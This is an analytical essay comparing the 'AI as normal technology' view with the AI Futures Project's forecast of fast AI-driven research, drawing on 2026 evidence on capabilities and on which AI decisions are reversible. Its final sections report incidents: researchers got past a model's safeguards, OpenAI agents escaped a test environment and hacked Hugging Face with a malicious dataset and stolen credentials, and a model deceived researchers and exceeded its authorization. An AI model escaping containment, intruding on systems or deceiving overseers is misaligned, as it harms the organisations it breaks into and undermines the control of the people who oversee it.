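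Narayanan and Kapoor use the same model to argue that harms and benefits arise when people deploy AI. They distinguish capability, or how well a system solves a given task, from power, or its ability to change its surroundings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI" as able both to prove unsolved theorems and to order materials and direct experiments. Proving a theorem is a capability, but ordering materials is a power that people can withhold by refusing to give the system an account and a budget.

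They therefore see many opportunities to correct mistakes. When a coding agent deletes a company's live data, as has happened, the company can restore a backup and stop giving agents access to the live database. The firm that sells the agent can make it ask permission before deleting anything, its customers can switch to a competitor, and a court can decide who pays. None of them has to foresee every problem, and a company that gives up on agents this year can try them again next year. In James's terms, the decision is not momentous, even if AI eventually transforms every industry, because the opportunity recurs and the decision is reversible.

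The example supports the argument that people will have many chances to correct mistakes because the agent did limited damage and nothing tried to stop the company from taking away its access. The argument therefore depends both on slow diffusion and on each failure leaving people able to respond.

### Why self-improvement might not lead to superintelligence

Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously and thinks companies could achieve it in the laboratory, but he calls it "a little bit silly" to assume that AGI and superintelligence would follow almost automatically. He separates four developments that people tend to conflate: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He holds that none implies any of the others.

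A company's announcement that an AI system had built its own successor could mean very different things. The system might have generated thousands of small design changes, tested them and kept those that worked, a kind of search that researchers have automated for years. Or it might have replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. Narayanan expects progress to be uneven because AI is much better at tasks with verifiable answers. A computer can check whether a model has become faster or cheaper to run, but checking whether it has become more creative is much harder because researchers have no clear test for creativity, even in people.

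He suggests that AI lags behind people here partly because someone who sleeps on a problem can come back the next day with a better way of thinking about it, which he believes today's AI systems cannot do. He presents his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that researchers still have to test.

His other argument would apply even to a system that could do all of this, because many obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. No amount of intelligence would give an exact weather forecast for a day next year, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them. In 2025 he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting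 geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Where people are not near the limit, he thinks they are held back by their learning and tools rather than their biology. Someone from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better. AI is another such tool, so he expects people who use it to keep improving as it does, and thinks they can stay ahead of AI systems that act alone.

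Narayanan and Kapoor have said that they could be wrong about this. In May 2025 they accepted that self-improvement might speed up AI research without limit and have some sudden effects, and they called for early warning systems. But they have described the scope of their framework in different ways. In 2025 Narayanan told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual pattern. In his 2026 keynote, he said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

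The 2026 version is easier to defend but gives less reassurance. Someone who puts the chance of such a discontinuity at 30% could accept the whole model, but it would not tell her what to expect if the discontinuity happened. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* itself warns that if its authors are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

### The jump in capabilities

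The blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project care most about that remaining possibility. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor's limits apply to AI systems roughly like today's, but not to the systems that a loop of self-improvement would produce. On this view, the model describes what happens if there is no jump, but does not show that the jump will not happen.

The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. Their 2025 essay discusses a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures explain why hospitals adopt AI slowly. Alexander, who is a doctor, replies that he and many of his colleagues ask ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for hospital approval. The AI Futures Project concludes that the boldest adopters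 determine how fast AI spreads. Its other example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" for several hours after what the AI Futures Project describes as an untested update. X took Grok down and soon put it back. The episode shows that a company may deploy AI carelessly, but also that it can withdraw a bad version within hours.

In the AI Futures Project's argument, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves. The project expects that once these companies have superintelligence, they will use it against the other bottlenecks, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar argument from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that advanced AI could learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. The comparison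 with electricity is weakest here, because an AI system might help the owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do.

The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning to learning from experience. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If AI systems learned as much from each hour of driving as teenagers do, most of the delay would disappear. One reader objected that teenagers may rely on abilities that evolved long before cars existed, in which case AI systems may not be able to catch up just by using data better.

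Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* does answer the main objection. It explains that they barely discuss recursive self-improvement because they think an AI system cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design.

This reply is convincing for some obstacles and much less so for others. A better AI system cannot make a ten-year observation of patients take one year. But many of the obstacles in the four-stage model are permissions, such as a manager's approval of a purchase or a regulator's approval of a use. A system good enough at persuasion or deception might get those permissions, or find a way to do without them. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that an AI system has only the power that people give it, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently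 capable system could take power for itself. Evidence about how slowly hospitals buy software cannot settle that disagreement.

The external obstacles also slow benefits more than harms. A company cannot sell a cancer drug until it has completed the trials, but someone who wanted to release a dangerous virus would not have to run any.

### Attackers do not wait for organisations to adapt

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI. He agrees that the American economy so far looks much as it would if AI were a normal technology, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. But he is far more worried about deliberate misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities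 that even its makers did not expect, and that this could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that an attacker with a capable model can do harm without waiting for the retraining, reorganisation and new laws that slow adoption by organisations. They therefore do not rely on slow diffusion to limit misuse. They argue that the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence, and that society can shift this balance by becoming more resilient.

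Their evidence comes mostly from computer security. In the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could take down the largest shopping sites. Society responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Later, programmers built tools that find vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

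Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone with the information for a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can make these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and such measures apply whether or not the attacker used AI. They prefer this approach to restrictions on AI models, which they think would reduce liberty more and work less well.

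Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. This creates a difficulty for their four-stage model. An attacker can use a new AI system the day it comes out, but a hospital has to buy software, train staff and replace old machines to defend itself, and they describe these steps as slow. They also admit that the American government has invested little in resilience. The four-stage model therefore supports starting on defences early, but it gives no reason to think they will be ready in time.

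The target of an attack also matters. A hospital can usually restore its computers after a break-in, at some cost, so society can learn from a series of cyberattacks. It might not get a similar chance with a pandemic. The AI Futures Project adds that the balance between attack and defence offers no protection if the defenders' AI systems can't be trusted. In the worse ending of its scenario, the United States and China use AI systems to defend against each other, and the two systems make a deal between themselves.

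Thompson's position is consistent, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Their economic argument is about how long organisations take to change, while their safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that a reader can accept the first argument and reject the second.

### Slow does not mean normal

Other critics accept that the effects may take decades but still object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems that could make most or all of a chief executive's big decisions. The post points out that such systems would have to think much as people do, with the same ability to generalise. No earlier general-purpose technology could do that, however long people took to adopt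 it.

The objection exposes a gap in the argument from history. Slow adoption is evidence about the organisations involved, but not about what they are adopting or whether they could reverse the decision later. Antibiotic resistance, for example, which the AI Futures Project mentions for a different purpose, developed over decades, and doctors still cannot undo it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" but thought it would not convey their disagreement with people who treat AI as a special case. The core of their view is the causal model, which they regard as such a weak claim that many readers find it almost tautological.

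That answers the complaint about the word, but it weakens the argument. It is hard to deny that AI affects society through the ways people use it, but it does not follow that the effects will take decades, or that people will stay in control while they arrive. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

### Description, prediction and prescription

The 2025 essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat AI.

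Proponents describe AI today as a tool under human control, whose effects depend on how people use it. Surveys and economic data can support or undermine this description. Proponents also predict that it will hold for far more advanced AI. This prediction relies on the comparison with electricity and, in Narayanan's latest version, on there being no discontinuity. Finally, they recommend that people keep AI a tool, give it power only under supervision and prepare for surprises. Someone who rejects the prediction could still follow most of this advice, and the AI Futures Project supports several of the same policies, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protections.

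The prediction partly depends on people following the prescription, and Narayanan does not claim that they will do so automatically. He said in his keynote that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems were perfectly aligned, and that preventing it would take hard political work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction" and acknowledges that people could make very different futures happen, including the one in *AI 2027*.

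This makes the prediction harder to test. If companies did hand control to AI systems, critics could say that the forecast had failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people had ignored their advice. To reduce the ambiguity, the two researchers are turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields.

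Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with Kaplan, since both sides think there is something people must refuse to hand over to AI. Kaplan expects the decisive choice to come by 2030, in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect managers, regulators and voters to face the question repeatedly for decades, and to be able to refuse later even if some of them agree at first.

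## Which view fits what has happened up to late 2026?

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*. The essay grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Both sides made the essay's predictions before 2026 began, so it is a fairer test of the two views than examples either side picked afterwards.

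### What both sides expected before strong AGI

They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and more cheaply. They agreed that until someone builds it, AI will broadly be a normal technology. When AI takes over one part of AI research, people will move to other parts and something else will hold up the work, so research will speed up, "but not dramatically so". AI will mostly be a tool that cannot work on its own for long, and industries will hand tasks over to it gradually.

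They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it within the next decade. It would learn new tasks at least as well as people do, so workers whose tasks it took over could not simply switch to others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think developers can only build strong AGI through long experience in the real world, which limits how fast they can progress. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of strong AGI was 2030, and his two co-authors' were 2033 and 2035.

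The two sides therefore agree about what early strong AGI would lead to but disagree about how likely it is. Events in 2026 can provide only indirect evidence on that disagreement, since all five authors expected strong AGI in 2029 or later.

### How the predictions have fared

One forecast was that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress since then is consistent with this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that recent models generally beat people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but that the models still do badly at complex debugging. Narayanan and Kapoor never thought high scores would mean much, because they think a system could top a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace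 a software engineer.

The prediction about autonomy has done worst, at least as worded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left AI agents to work on research projects for six days. The agents debugged the machines they had rented and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the research was poor, so the prediction still holds if "operating autonomously" means doing the whole job well.

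The authors also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. How far this counts against the prediction depends on how much of the work people did. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can often check a proof.

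None of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, so we can't judge whether they were too cautious about everyday reliability for another three years.

### Longer tasks and a shorter ruler

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system's predicted chance of success is 50%. Task length here means human working time, and the AI may finish much sooner.

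*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last increase is two doublings in six months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's 3 hours is exact, the doubling time over those six months could have been anywhere from six weeks to eight months.

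The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and tasks that take a person weeks are expensive to write and to time.

Most firms would also not leave a system unsupervised if it succeeded only half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

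Equal proportional increases on METR's chart don't mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, a straight line on the chart understates how much harder recent gains were than early ones.

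In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests of AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

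Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the horizons METR can measure are misleading about real work. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. The evidence for faster research is strongest at Anthropic, but he uses little or no data from that company, which has not published comparable detail.

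### More accurate, but not much more dependable

Narayanan's finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is based on two benchmarks and models that three companies released over about 24 months. Reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points in that time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which sets out the framework, borrows its idea of reliability from safety-critical engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) asks four things about an agent:

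- whether it behaves the same way each time it runs (consistency);
- whether it copes when conditions change (robustness);
- whether it can tell when it is likely to fail (predictability);
- how much damage it does when it fails (safety).

These results fit the normal-technology view, since a firm has to keep checking an agent that fails unpredictably. But they do not show that reliability will keep improving slowly. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes the choice-point view seriously, suggested in a 2025 discussion with Narayanan (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*) that AI may lack just one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own errors. Once it had them, reliability might improve quickly across many tasks. Narayanan thought a long period of improvement was more likely, but agreed that it was not logically necessary.

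### Little sign of AI in the wider economy

Most firms have seen little effect from AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small changes, and three years is a long window for a technology whose abilities have changed so much in that time.

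The US Census Bureau changed its question about firms' use of AI in November 2025, so a rise in reported adoption between earlier and later surveys may partly reflect the new wording. The number of users is also weak evidence of whether a firm has reorganised its work, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls the adoption of AI so far "totally normal, and boring even". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he argues that a few enthusiasts try a new tool, others watch them, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. He bases this on earlier technologies and offers no new data.

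Even at AI companies, model improvement has sped up less than coding. Anthropic reported that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to METR, Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had before. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, but we would expect this gap if writing code was only one of several things slowing research.

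### How much faster is AI research at Anthropic?

Anthropic rated Claude as leading less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. The company was grading its own product, and people can reasonably disagree about what it means to lead a piece of research. Anthropic also did not think that its pace had doubled for any sustained period. It has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, as Rodriguez recounts, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

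Anthropic then invited METR to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After also considering other evidence, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

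METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic expanding its computing power faster than before. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers mainly used as an assistant. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon".

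Including unreleased models changes the estimate a lot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the trend had not changed, apart from one jump. People who follow the subject closely had underestimated the speed-up. Zvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

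METR listed several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's decision to redact much of METR's evidence, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

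The joint essay predicted that research would not accelerate "dramatically" before strong AGI. Anthropic uses the same word for its threshold, and Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that the company appears to have crossed it. That is close to a failed prediction. But if METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the doubling in pace, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly below the threshold. With a range of 1.3 to 3, nobody can be sure whether Anthropic has crossed it.

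### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The threshold argument holds only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a bigger improvement next time, even if the company adds no researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate what it would take. A company that doubles its pace once and then stays at the new speed has not reached it.

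The economists measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The economists estimate from past growth that, over time, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. For the loop to return at least as much as went in, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, so a full point must raise it by at least about 15% (1% divided by 0.065).

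Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

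The economists think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the effect per point is growing. By the same arithmetic, reaching 15% a point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from the newest internal model at about twelvefold. That does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because the newest model is stronger than Opus 4.8 and the required gain is therefore larger. METR also considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and their individual gains are not the same as the company's gain.

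Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop might also make AI much better at narrow tasks, such as raising benchmark scores, without making it better at the rest of research or at most jobs. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the loop too.

An observer also can't tell from speed alone whether the self-improvement loop is sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the feedback is stronger, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. This can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast without it, for example because a company is spending more.

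Even if automating AI research leads to explosive growth, that might take years. In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026), AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. That is far faster than electrification, but much slower than the few months in the *AI 2027* scenario.

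### Good engineers, poor researchers

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small model. METR used one such test to compare what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers in a public contest had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300.

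Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group that includes Narayanan and Kapoor, tested an AI agent on work that no program can score. They gave the agent, which ran on Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

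They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in similar ways.

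Yet the agents did all the engineering, even though nearly all of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected them to fail. The test also bears on Cotra's suggestion about noticing errors, because the AIs detected mistakes much better than they corrected them. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

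Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. This limit matters more here, because if progress depends mostly on improving scores, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal.

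### Why both sides can claim the record

Judging by ordinary users, Vinsel considers AI a normal technology. Zvi writes that simple extrapolation from what is happening inside Anthropic puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both can be right about what they are looking at, because both views predict fast progress in capabilities and slow adoption before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect most of the economy to change little until AI research is far ahead of it.

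Suppose someone thinks this combination was 90% likely if the normal-technology view is true and 80% likely if the choice-point view is true. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If she started at 50% on the normal-technology view, she should now be at about 53%. Another year of slow adoption would hardly change her estimate.

METR's findings at Anthropic are more informative. A doubling of pace, mostly due to AI, would be less likely if other bottlenecks quickly took over whenever AI automated part of the research, so it somewhat favours the choice-point view. The failures of judgment count against that view, because a system that cannot tell a promising idea from a poor one still needs researchers to direct it.

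### What would tell the two views apart?

In their 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan named several observations that would change Narayanan's mind. He said a general assistant good enough to handle his email and book flights would be a "big shift", because it would mean half a dozen obstacles had been overcome within a year or two. Evidence that AI companies were letting AI lead teams, decide on purchases and move significant sums would "substantially" change his views. So would an AI system that learned a messy real-world job almost entirely in the laboratory.

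The other side's threshold argument could also turn out to be wrong. Its second premise is that automation makes research much faster, and that premise would fail if AI did more and more of the research at a company while progress returned to its old pace.

| Observation | View it would support | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general assistant handles email and travel dependably | Choice-point | Narayanan's team found that reliability rose only 5–10 points in about two years. |
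| AI learns a messy real-world job mostly in the laboratory | Choice-point | In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the engineering but lacked judgment. |
| AI companies let AI run teams and control money | Choice-point | METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant. |
| Each ECI point raises research productivity by 15% or more | Choice-point | Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9%, and rising. |
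| AI does more of the research but the pace falls back | Normal-technology | METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this. |
| New models keep failing at open-ended research | Normal-technology | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. |

Only people inside AI companies can make several of these observations. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their own research and put little effort into products, so the public would see few effects until late. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because he expects much of the learning to require deployment, but he supports rules that would let outsiders find out whether it is happening. At present, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

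## Which decisions about AI can be taken back?

In June 2026 the US government reversed a decision about AI within three weeks of making it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few trusted partners could use. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model was available again the next day.

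According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested several weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and says they could find the same vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the episode differently, saying officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

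### Three senses of reversal

Whether the government really reversed its decision depends on what "reversed" means. It can mean any of these:

- withdrawing the decision, so that it no longer applies from now on;
- restoring the earlier situation, so that people have the same choices as before;
- undoing the effects, so that nothing remains of what the decision caused in the meantime.

The government withdrew the controls on Fable 5 completely, but this only partly restored the earlier situation. The model came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic also promised the government wider early access to its future models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.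 Withdrawing the controls couldn't undo their earlier effects, such as any deadline a customer missed in June because the model was unavailable.

Reversing a decision also takes effort and often has a time limit. If a thief copies your password, you can change it in a few minutes, which solves the problem if he hasn't logged in yet. If he has, the change keeps him out from then on but can't undo his having read your messages.

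Under James's test, being able to stop does not make a decision reversible, since anyone can put down a gun after firing it. But people need not be able to undo every effect, as long as what they lose, like the year James's chemist loses, is small compared with the stake. When the stake is people's lives, an effect that nobody can undo may be most of the loss.

### Seven decisions compared

The table applies the three senses and James's three marks to seven kinds of decision. Here, an opportunity counts as unique if at least one possible answer would end the chance to choose again.

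| Decision | Can people withdraw it? | Can they restore the earlier situation? | Can they undo the effects? | Which of James's marks does it have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Only the company's own copy | No, once others have copies | No | Unique and irreversible; the stake depends on how far the model is ahead of public ones |
| Offering a model through a company's servers | Yes, within hours | Mostly | Not what users have already done with it | Sometimes a significant stake |
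| Starting or stopping a training run | Yes, if staff notice a problem in time | Mostly, from saved copies of the model | Not lost time, or harm the model did outside | Usually a significant stake at most |
| Letting AI systems direct AI research | Probably at first | Less and less, as people leave or lose track of the work | Nobody knows | Possibly all three |
| Building a data centre | Cheaply before construction, expensively afterwards | Slowly and in part | Not the money spent or the models trained there | A significant stake |
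| Exporting chips | Future shipments only | Not until the chips are out of date | Not what buyers have done with them | Each shipment is irreversible, but few have a significant stake |
| Passing or postponing a law | Yes, through a new law or sometimes a court | In part | Not what people did in the meantime | A significant stake |

These are typical cases, and the details can greatly change how reversible a decision is. For example, a training run is normally easy to stop, but stopping it helps little if the model has already broken into somebody else's computers.

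### Stopping the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in by using a malicious dataset to make one of the company's machines run their code. From there they collected credentials, the digital keys that the company's services use, and over a weekend they moved into several of its internal computer clusters. Hugging Face closed the vulnerability, removed the intruders, rebuilt the machines and replaced the keys. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models and datasets that the public uses.

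Hugging Face could therefore stop the attack and undo most of its effects. But the intruders had gained access to some internal datasets, and nothing can make that data secret again from anyone who has read it. As far as is known, the lasting harm was limited. If agents with the same skills had reached a hospital or a power grid, they could have done damage that changing keys would not repair.

A company can stop a test at any time, but it will do so only if it knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI was badly placed to reverse its decision to run the test. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which AI model had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

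OpenAI has since been reviewing what its models did elsewhere. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Training pauses and what resumed

Right after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each research project before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well.) When it was published,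 OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a model OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI next paused training in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months, and its headline links the pause to a different problem, agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company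 fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales but avoided the risk of GPT-6.1 misbehaving with millions of users.

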